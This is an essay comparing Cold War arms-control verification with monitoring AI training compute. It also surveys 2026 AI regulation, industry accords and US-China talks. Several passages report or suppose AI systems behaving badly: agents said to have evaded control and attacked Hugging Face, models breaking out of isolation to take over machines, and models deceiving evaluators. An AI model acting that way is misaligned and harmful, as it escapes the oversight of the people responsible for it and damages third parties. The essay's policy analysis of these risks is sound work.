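In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and demanded inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. The SALT I agreement later limited missile launchers without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which could see launchers but not the missiles inside them, so the negotiators limited launchers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) instead credits a change in the missiles themselves. In the early 1960s Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch pads. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in hardened silos and looked nothing like the space programme, so American intelligence could tell them apart with little help from better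 satellites. The Soviet Union also had a reason to refuse the 1964 freeze that was unrelated to monitoring, since it had fewer weapons and a freeze would have kept it behind.

### Telling uses apart, and keeping them apart

Vaynman and Volpe explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. When it is low, a state needs more monitoring to detect a violation. Distinguishability depends on the technology's physical features, whether its military and civilian uses develop along the same path, how its owners deploy it, and how fast a civilian version can become a military one.

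Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, which depends partly on how cheap the technology is. If integration is high, an inspector who comes to check one thing will see many others. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 29 episodes in the history of 24 weapons technologies on both scales.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles (2 episodes, including long-range missiles after 1970) | Inspections are risky but less necessary (16, including warships and aircraft) |
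| Hard to tell apart | Inspections are necessary but tolerable (6, including nuclear and chemical technology) | "Dead zone" (5, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology) |

Nuclear technology shows why the second scale matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, so only inspectors can tell what it is doing. But nuclear plants are separate from other facilities, so inspecting one reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Countries without nuclear weapons therefore accepted quite intrusive inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

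Anti-satellite weapons could not be cleanly separated from peaceful spacecraft, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans couldn't find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. By 1984 the Reagan administration was arguing that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections would expose too much. Talks failed three times between 1978 and 1989, though the general state of US-Soviet relations presumably contributed.

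Vaynman and Volpe found an agreement for only one of the five technologies in the dead zone, biotechnology, and that agreement has serious verification problems. This pattern fits their theory, but it rests on only five cases, and they assigned the scores themselves.

### Where do AI data centres fall?

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. However, they mean military AI systems, whose purpose is hidden in their code. They didn't score data centres, and they excluded components such as microprocessors.

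Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, placed large training clusters between missile silos and biotechnology in an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks. A large site is fairly easy to recognise from outside, but it is harder to tell what its chips are computing, and an operator can switch from running a chatbot to training a model within hours. Civilian and military uses are also very closely integrated. The same cluster may serve customers, researchers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, so an inspector who checks its workload may learn how a laboratory organises its training and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power.

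Counting a data centre's chips is therefore more like inspecting a warship, while checking what the chips are doing is more like inspecting a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. This favours agreements that rely on counting chips or switching them off.

A compute limit also avoids part of the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe. It applies to a large training run whatever its purpose, so inspectors have to distinguish large runs from everything else, but not military models from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s. The great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, and spies could have verified the ban because they wouldn't have needed to tell a truck from a military vehicle. But the ban would have eliminated every civilian truck, just as a compute limit would block every harmless model that needed a larger run.

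Exempting military sites would make inspections easier to accept. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman think that a stricter deal might have been impossible and that imperfect monitoring may be enough. But a bomb needs uranium or plutonium from plants that inspectors can watch, whereas a military data centre that has its chips needs nothing else to train a forbidden model. Even a modest exemption could therefore make a low limit on training compute ineffective.

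### Three inspections or seven?

Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* records the bargaining over how many inspections to allow each year. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three, while the United States suggested 20. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying that the West wanted to send in spies. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven and the Soviets were back to two or three. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

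This looks like strong support for Coe and Vaynman, since the final treaty covered only what each side could monitor for itself. Soviet leaders complained about espionage throughout. They weren't opposed to inspections in principle, since they accepted them under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which didn't expose Soviet territory.

But fear of spying doesn't explain the gap between three and seven inspections very well. If a government can tolerate three visits a year to the sites of earthquakes, four more wouldn't obviously do much more harm. The Americans had reasons to care about the difference. Soviet scientists expected at most 60 unexplained tremors a year. If there were 60, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random, three inspections would have a 23% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 47% chance.

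The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, also argued that with only three inspections, the United States would never dare to use the last one, and that after using the first it would face a long debate about whether to use the others. An inspection quota loses much of its value if the inspecting side keeps holding inspections in reserve.

The two sides also disagreed about how many inspections Dean had offered. According to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December 1962 to accept what he believed was Dean's offer of two to four. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, insisted that he had said eight to ten, and his aide confirmed it. Khrushchev may have felt that he had accepted an American proposal and then been asked for more. In July 1963 he withdrew his agreement to any inspections.

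The partial ban let both militaries keep testing. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued for more tests since 1961, and preparations for larger underground tests began the month the treaty was signed. Kennedy also had to get the treaty through the Senate. The Soviet Union probably resisted inspections on demand because they were intrusive. The failure to agree on a number of inspections between three and seven looks more like ordinary bargaining, in which neither side wanted the full ban enough to give way.

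### Germs, chemicals and managed access

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no standing system of inspection. Negotiations on a protocol to add one collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Daley lists disputes over companies' secrets, research on defence against biological weapons, and export controls. The first two fit the trade-off, but the third was about trade.

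Better evidence for the trade-off comes from ten years earlier. Western governments had just discovered an enormous Soviet biological weapons programme, and an inspection system might have shown whether Russia had ended it. According to a history of the programme that Coe and Vaynman cite in their article's online appendix, the United States passed up this opportunity mainly to protect its own defensive research. Inspections would have required states to give up a lot of secrecy for a poor chance of catching a violator, since the organisms are microscopic and the equipment has ordinary uses.

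Negotiations over chemical weapons were more successful. In 1984 the Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted inspectors to have unimpeded access to every military or government site. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs and the intelligence agencies objected that any country could then enter secret American facilities just by filing a complaint. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 nevertheless lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice anywhere on another member's territory.

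Managed access made this tolerable. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It may limit sample analysis to whether particular chemicals are present, and it may let inspectors choose a limited number of buildings at random instead of searching them all. If it withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

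It also helped that Soviet policy on inspections softened from the mid-1980s and that chemical weapons had a narrow military role, which made military secrets fairly easy to keep separate. The chemical industry had more to lose, and pressed for limits to protect its trade secrets. AI companies would presumably do the same.

The convention is good evidence that states will agree to challenge inspections with managed access, but it gives little evidence that these inspections catch cheats, because no member requested one in its first 25 years. Some of the methods would work in data centres. Inspectors could check serial numbers while covers hid the cabling, or choose which server rooms to visit at random. Covers are less useful when inspectors need to know what the chips are computing, because the computation is itself the secret. Checking it would require equipment that reports only whether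 the computation complied with the agreement.

### Inside a missile factory

The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. Both sides needed inspections because the missiles' mobile launchers could move at night and escape satellites. In the first round of talks, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". Critics called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have opened even a breakfast cereal factory to inspection. The demand was easy to make while everyone expected the Soviet Union to refuse. As an agreement came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States, where they might learn about stealth technology and radar.

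The solution was narrower and more technical. The Soviet Union made a banned missile, the SS-20, in the same factory as a permitted one, the SS-25. The two had identical first stages, but their second stages had different dimensions. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could tell the missiles apart without anyone opening the canister. Soviet officials later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed, so they evidently cared about very small leaks of information. The treaty also ended inspections after a fixed period, which limited how much inspectors could learn.

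The scanner was only one cause. In 1986 Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and disorganisation. When Marshal Akhromeev warned the Politburo that inspectors would see the poor state of Soviet divisions in Europe, the civilians outvoted him. Inspections would also help Mikhail Gorbachev supervise his own military industry. By 1987 he was offering more access than the United States would accept.

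Coe and Vaynman classify this as a case where leaders came to see the trade-off as mild. That description is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any change of mind about inspections could count as a reassessment of the trade-off. The scanner is more convincing evidence because it reduced what inspectors could learn, regardless of what anyone believed.

The START treaties, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, also included inspections of specific military equipment. By then each side could easily recognise the other's missiles, so inspectors had a narrow job. The last of these treaties, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, and Rakotoarimanga (2026) notes in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* that no binding arrangement replaced its monitoring of American and Russian nuclear forces. The expiry shows that accepting inspections once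 doesn't guarantee they will continue, though it isn't evidence that they were too intrusive.

### Secrets in harmless-looking data

Daley argues in War on the Rocks that better technology can worsen the trade-off, even if it lets inspectors detect more with less access, because the analysis that finds a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from data that look harmless. Routine compliance reports could, over time, reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of broken chips could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine either with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and publications. The inspected state also has to worry about what its rival could infer from the stored data with the tools available in ten years.

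Even yes-or-no answers can reveal roughly how much compute a training run used. Suppose a device reports only whether the run used less than a certain amount. If inspectors could choose a new amount each time they asked, each answer could halve the range of possible values, and ten answers could narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. Fixing the threshold in advance would prevent this.

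Daley fears that a state worried about leaks will restrict its data, leaving its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival's politicians would then demand more access, which would worry the state further. Opponents of an agreement can intensify this cycle by treating any conceivable method of evasion as proof that verification is inadequate. In the test-ban debate, they pointed out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity. This was physically possible, but the two sides disagreed about how practical it was, and governments couldn't use seismology to determine how much of the remaining risk to accept.

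To slow the loop, Daley proposes a requirement called filterability. Under it, evidence of compliance should be separable from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Before anyone relies on a monitoring method, testers should measure what it leaks when inspectors use it repeatedly and combine its results with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether filterability can be achieved against a hostile state.

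Filterability builds on an idea that Vaynman calls demonstrable control in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). A state that admits a rival's sensor needs to know that it collects only what the two sides agreed on. To prove this, the rival may have to explain how the sensor works, which it may not want to do.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis raises both τ, the chance of detection, and W, the inspecting state's advantage in a conflict. Whether agreement becomes easier or harder depends on which effect is larger, and Daley has no measurements of either. However, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* points out that agreements become easier when a state can see more without permission, because the other side gains no secrecy by refusing to sign. If China can estimate an American laboratory's schedule from satellite images and job advertisements, it will do so with or without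 a treaty, so only the additional secrets that inspections reveal should count against an agreement.

### When rivals accept intensive checks

Intrusive inspections do not always make agreements less likely. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted them in the INF Treaty. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2026) examines about 225 agreements made since 1713 to explain when rivals accept arms control. It argues that political upheaval, such as a new leader or public unrest, makes each side less sure what the other will do. States that used to trust each other informally then hedge by signing an agreement with light monitoring. States that expected each other to cheat start to think cooperation might be possible, but take the risk only with intensive verification.

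The coordination game from RAND's model shows why the second path could work. With c = 2, a country has to be 60% confident that its rival is complying before it holds back. If it starts at 10%, a clean inspection report raises its confidence to 60% only if the inspectors had at least a 93% chance of detecting a violation. If a change of leadership in the rival country raises its starting confidence to 50%, a 33% chance is enough. Inspections that were far too weak can therefore become sufficient without any change in technology, and countries may no longer need inspections that are too intrusive to accept.

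Vaynman's account of the INF Treaty fits this. American officials weren't sure that Gorbachev was sincere, and Soviet advisers were studying Ronald Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. She admits that precise accounts of Soviet thinking are scarce, so her argument about the Soviet side is partly a guess. Upheaval can also make a government too weak or too nervous to negotiate, and she claims only that it helps on average.

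Some states have wanted to be inspected. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. But they recognised that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack. If a country's rivals suspected it of secretly training a dangerous model, it might see the same benefit in inspections.

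If two countries already expect each other to cheat, neither may be willing to sign an agreement without inspections. Inspections make an agreement least likely when they cover sites that hold many unrelated secrets. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could help by reporting only whether a state complied. The UN inspectors in Iraq had roughly that role until the CIA infiltrated them, so the inspected state has to believe that nobody else can access what the inspector sees.

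### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Coe and Vaynman treat building weapons as a waste that both sides would like to avoid, but training AI models can pay for itself. If k in the earlier example changes from a cost of 0.1 to a profit of 0.3, the minimum detection rate rises from 43% to 71%, even before counting any secrets that inspectors learn. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, objects more broadly that AI is a general-purpose technology for which states compete over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy, rather than a class of weapons that negotiators can count and cap. This objection suggests that a compute limit would restrict something both governments want for many other reasons. It doesn't show that a limit is impossible to verify, since inspectors can count chips.

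Some nuclear agreements also depended on rough equality between the superpowers. Neither expected a few extra missiles to give it permanent control. Daley warns that a large enough lead in AI might give one side that control, in which case the leader would have little interest in giving its rival early warning. In his argument about monitoring, he assumes that both sides want some warning but doesn't try to show that they do.

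Theft is a bigger danger with AI than with weapons such as missiles. A spy who copies a model's weights can run the model at once, whereas building a missile from a stolen design takes factories and years. Inspections that risked exposing weights could therefore shift the balance of power much further than most weapons inspections. Leaked training methods would take longer to use but might also let a rival catch up.

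Inspectors of AI training might learn some information that both governments are glad to share, which would make agreement easier. This rarely happens when inspectors visit a missile factory. If an AI system that escapes control would endanger everyone, a state may want its rival to learn how to prevent that. It may still hesitate to publish the method, since the details could also help the rival build stronger models. Coe and Vaynman assume instead that an inspected state never benefits from what inspectors learn, because it would already have published anything it gained by sharing.

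## What monitoring have governments and companies accepted or refused?

The EU, China and some American states already require companies to write documents about themselves, which is the lightest kind of monitoring. No government has agreed to the heaviest kind, which is letting a rival country's inspectors into its data centres.

### Documents that companies must produce

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer must also record how much compute the training used, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

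California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, though most of its duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

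China's rules depend on the service a company offers and set no compute threshold. A company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration if the service could influence public opinion, a condition that covers most chatbots. A 2024 technical document specifies a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and requires at least 90% of the sampled answers to be acceptable. Many of the questions concern forbidden political content, so passing is weak evidence about whether anyone could lose control of the model.

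| Law | Who is covered | What goes to the government | Who may check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice of the model, serious incidents, technical records on request | The Commission, or experts it appoints |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety incidents, summaries of risks from internal use | No required outside audit, but the attorney general can sue |
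| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much as in California | Safety incidents within 72 hours | No required outside audit, but a new state office oversees developers |
| China's generative AI measures | Services open to the public | Security assessment, algorithm filing | Regulators, who may inspect training data and algorithms |

None of these laws would verify a compute limit by itself, because nobody routinely counts chips or reads power meters. The EU comes closest, because the Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, if the company's documents aren't enough. Chinese regulators can also look at how a company trained its model, but the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the current rules give outside evaluators no continuing role during development. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which is only guidance, mentions models that deceive evaluators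 or improve themselves and recommends that developers validate safety during training.

A company could break an agreement without releasing a model, and SB 53 addresses this better than the other laws. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But the company assesses those risks itself, and it can satisfy the law with a document that doesn't guide its decisions. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and uses another in practice.

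The penalties also differ. European fines can reach 3% of revenue, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. A violation of SB 53 costs at most $1 million, which is unlikely to deter a company that expects to gain much more by being first.

Audits have met more resistance than reports. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required an outside audit every year, though his main stated objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. SB 53 then passed without an audit requirement. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice that explains how to comply with the AI Act, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses the code must still comply with the Act, but the Commission has to assess its compliance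 separately.

Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that bills to require it have stalled in Congress. The July draft of one such bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), treats a model that evades the control of its developer or user as a serious risk. OpenAI's agents did roughly that in the same month, when they attacked Hugging Face.

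### Letting a government test the model

Officials can learn more by testing a model than by reading about it. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the Commerce Department in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first.

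An executive order in June set up government reviews of powerful models before release. The signed order gives officials 30 days with each model, down from 90 in an earlier draft. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Trump had put off signing the earlier draft after objections from industry, including David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI. American developers released 59 notable models last year. If all of them were reviewed, officials would be testing about five at any time with a 30-day period, compared with about 15 with a 90-day period.

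The White House went through its testing framework with the leading companies in August but had no plans to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Smaller laboratories objected, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The need to keep test questions secret doesn't justify hiding the rules, because a test can't reassure a foreign government that doesn't know what counts as failing.

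Money also limits government testing. Lee and Hedlin report that the Commerce Department's testing office has $15 million a year, while Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million. The American budget is about $250,000 per notable model, less than the price of some AI servers. Mandatory tests might not help much with so little funding. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that OpenAI's plan for a federal law lists obligations that must be met in sequence, without stating their prerequisites. The plan's evaluations, audits and comparable reports all need other things to be in place first.

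American companies already accept some foreign inspection of their AI models. British government testers probe the models for weaknesses before release, and the EU can demand access to a model as a condition of selling it in Europe. The companies accept this because Britain is an ally and Europe is a large market, but neither reason would persuade OpenAI to give the Chinese government access to its models.

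### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes it nearly in full. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

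Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* judges the accord by the standard American officials apply to agreements with companies that have risky foreign investors. Such agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The article's author used to negotiate them for the government.

The accord is unlikely to be very effective. Most of the signatories already tested their models, many already used outside testers, and the accord doesn't require a company to delay a model that fails. The article mainly criticizes the accord for leaving the companies' commercial incentives unchanged. In terms of RAND's model, it doesn't reduce the temptation to race.

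Anyone can verify some parts of the accord, such as whether a company has appointed a board committee or hired an auditor. It is much harder to check whether controls are "robust", and the companies don't have to publish the auditors' findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so six clean reports might each be based on a different standard. Lee and Hedlin add that the accord sets no deadlines and doesn't require companies to report problems to a regulator.

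Regulators could hardly enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and Infosecurity Magazine reports that he told companies to police themselves. The accord's central sentence says the signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers. Homeland Security Newswire says any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could prove such a sentence false. That criticism is slightly too harsh, since the accord ends by saying that each company is "committed to doing this", but the commitment has no date or penalty.

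The companies' promise on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month is better in this respect, because anyone will be able to check in January whether they kept it. The accord also says that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law. It presumably appealed to the White House because it didn't require legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

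### What people in the industry have asked for

Anthropic used to lobby mainly for transparency laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and a bill in Illinois. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that these laws are no longer enough. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that upset the cybersecurity industry worldwide. He wants the law to require that qualified third parties test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

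According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's proposed rules would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also pass a threshold for revenue or research spending. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's and would cover many small developers by itself, but the financial threshold excludes most of them. Counting research spending improves on counting revenue alone, because a well-funded laboratory with no product could train an enormous model and still fall below California's $500 million revenue threshold. A cheap but dangerous model from a small company would fall below both of Anthropic's proposed thresholds.

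Amodei's November essay lists five principles for legislation, including third-party testing and a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building better ones. Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that the audits and risk reports would constrain developers, because a developer that wanted to game a report probably could.

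The July letter from more than 1,300 employees asked for less. According to the Institute for Progress, the signatories wanted the government to be able to pace automated AI research through international coordination. They didn't propose a speed, which probably made the letter easier to sign. They can't open their employers' records to inspectors, but inspectors would depend heavily on people like them to report violations, so it is mildly encouraging that so many signed.

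The industry is divided. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter urging Washington not to restrict models with public weights, and more than 100 companies signed it, including Google, IBM and Microsoft. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) notes that Anthropic was conspicuously missing. Models with public weights are harder to monitor after release because anyone can run a copy without telling the developer.

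### Why companies can't simply agree among themselves

Amodei concedes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support. Under American competition law, it can be illegal for rivals to agree to improve their products more slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big car makers for conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled. Good intentions may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, because the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is dangerous.

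Despite these cases, rivals can usually share test methods and information about security flaws, and they can jointly ask Congress for a law. An agreement not to train above 10²⁶ FLOP next year looks much more like the car makers' conspiracy. This is why Amodei's second step, coordination among companies in democracies, includes an exemption from antitrust law, according to a column by Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express.

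Milder versions have the same problem. 新智元's *Dario提全球AI限速三步计划！奥特曼马斯克第一时间支持* (2026) gives an example of Amodei's proposed checkpoints. Once a model can break out of most of the common systems used to isolate it, its developer must show that it won't escape and take over other machines before going further. If several companies agreed on that rule, a company whose model failed the test would have to hold back its product because of an agreement with its competitors.

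A self-regulatory body with government backing might have solved this. Sinha writes that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) stopped one in August by telephoning the president and arguing that it would entrench the three leading laboratories. A month later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted that "Dario is right". Mok (2026) recounts in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* that Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the pacing essay within hours. None of the three named a rate at which to slow down, so their support did not commit them to any specific limit.

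### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to open a regular dialogue on AI. American officials also proposed a channel for each side to notify the other of certain AI incidents that affect national security, and at their summit later that month Trump and Xi apparently agreed to set it up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the leaders' November understanding on military AI as a rule that no major military operation should start without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government has published terms for verifying the understanding or the channel.

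In November 2024, Washington and Beijing said that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is hard to see how either side could check this. An inspector would need to watch officers use a classified command system, and even then could not tell whether a person was thinking about the machine's suggestions or approving them automatically. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) treats the statement as a precedent for cooperation. It is a precedent for talking about shared dangers, but both governments already had strong reasons to keep these decisions in human hands, so it is little evidence of whether they would accept a limit that required them to give something up.

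A more practical problem with the incident channel, Lee and Hedlin argue, is that neither country's companies give their government the information it would need to pass on. American companies have no federal duty to provide it. The Chinese government has plenty of authority over its companies, but that authority is split among several agencies, some without much technical expertise. Many of China's experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's best models.

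Silence on the channel would therefore be weak evidence that no incident had occurred. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 30% chance that a Chinese laboratory has had a serious incident this year, and that Beijing would report one in five such incidents. If no report arrives, the chance falls only to about 26%. A channel can still prevent a crisis when one side wants to explain that an attack came from a runaway system and not from its army, but it does not help detect cheating.

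The Center for American Progress, a think tank, had urged both sides to use the September talks to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, but warned against expecting a treaty. The public results don't include such a discussion. The Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions on China in November, the month the two leaders met.

### Four levels of global coordination

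Amodei's third step is to try to coordinate with China and other authoritarian states. He divides this step into four levels: a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, mandatory common tests for dangerous abilities before a model's release, a limit on how fast AI may improve AI, and a complete pause. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he thinks agreement on a complete pause is "unlikely".

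| Level | Commitment | What inspectors would have to see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI-assisted biological weapons | Safeguards on available models, and any secret weapons work |
| 2 | Common tests before release | The final version of each model, its safeguards and its test results |
| 3 | A limit on the speed of self-improvement | Research experiments, the AI agents running them, and unreleased models |
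| 4 | A full pause | All large clusters, declared or hidden, either off or doing only permitted work |

The first level is attractive because no government openly wants biological weapons. Inspectors could check from outside whether a public chatbot refuses to help make them. But they couldn't tell whether a military laboratory was using a private model to make them. The treaty that already bans these weapons has no regular inspections either. A first-level agreement would therefore restrain terrorists and careless companies more than it would restrain states.

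The second level needs access to each model but not to the whole data centre. Much of it could start without a treaty, because American evaluators can already download and test many leading Chinese models, but only after release, when nobody can recall the weights. Chinese evaluators cannot download the best American models, so they would depend on a test that reveals only the score.

The third level is the hardest to check. According to Sinha, Amodei compares it to the SALT missile agreements, but satellites can't count improvements to an algorithm as they can missiles. Sinha concludes that the third level needs a measuring tool that nobody has built.

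Amodei admits that limits on inputs such as compute might be "gameable". Suppose a rule let each company use at most 10% of its chips for experiments run by AI agents. If better methods cut the compute needed for each experiment to a third every year, the same chips could run nine times as many experiments after two years. A company could also describe research agents as ordinary coding assistants for its staff, and inspectors monitoring the chips would see no obvious difference. They would have to read the experiments themselves, which are probably what a laboratory most wants to keep from its rivals.

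A full pause requires far more of the parties, but inspectors would need to learn less, at least at declared sites, where they might only have to confirm that the chips were off. They would still have to look for hidden clusters, and the pause would be harder to verify if data centres kept serving customers. The four levels are ordered by how much they restrict development, so a government that adopted them in order would face the hardest verification problem at the third level, before the easier one at the fourth. It might make more sense to skip the third level or replace it with a plain limit on training compute.

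### Objections from Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected the pacing proposal within days. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that whoever wins AI wins. Bessent has said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. These statements imply that W, the winner's advantage in the Leuven model, is close to its maximum, where cooperation is hardest. Two weeks later Trump signed the accord, so he apparently objected to binding limits and not to every kind of oversight. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* also describes a turn away from the administration's 2025 policy, which treated light regulation as the way to beat China.

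Sacks, as Sinha reports, argues instead that Anthropic and OpenAI don't need anybody's permission if they want to slow down, and that companies that release misaligned models already risk lawsuits. The first point ignores the prisoner's dilemma, since neither company may want to slow down alone. The second point is stronger, because fault-based liability does make carelessness expensive. But OpenAI's agents attacked a company that wasn't its customer, and a lawsuit comes after the damage. No company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that worries the people who signed the July letter.

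Beijing objects that pacing would keep China behind. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, asked about the proposal on 14 September, said that threat narratives and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance of AI. Zhao reads this as a response to how Amodei framed the issue, so Beijing could still accept some form of pacing later. The state newspaper Global Times more bluntly described an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as Alberto quotes it in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

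The Chinese complaint has some basis in the text. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" by blocking chip sales, punishing companies that train on American models' outputs, and preventing theft of weights. He argues that a large lead gives democracies time to be careful. That may be true, but a large lead also makes the fourth level less likely. In the Leuven example, a gap of 0.2 roughly doubles the harm a catastrophe would have to cause for the laggard to join a pausing leader. Sinha points out that the essay has three paragraphs on chips and only one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing, although sharing evidence of danger is one of the few things that could make the laggard more willing to stop.

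### Is it just self-interest?

Other critics think the leading companies want rules that protect their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf therefore doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. Sinha cites the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. If models above a certain ability need a certificate, companies that already have one gain an advantage over those that don't.

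There is some evidence against the simplest version of the claim that Anthropic supports regulation out of self-interest. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, which a company that had captured its regulators would presumably have avoided. Anthropic also let METR's staff into its offices before any law required it. Still, these facts don't rule out self-interest. Nobody can establish Amodei's motives, and they may not matter much, because a rule that a company supports for selfish reasons can still be a good rule. Who chooses the auditor and who sets the threshold matter more, and critics of the industry are right to want neither decision left to Anthropic.

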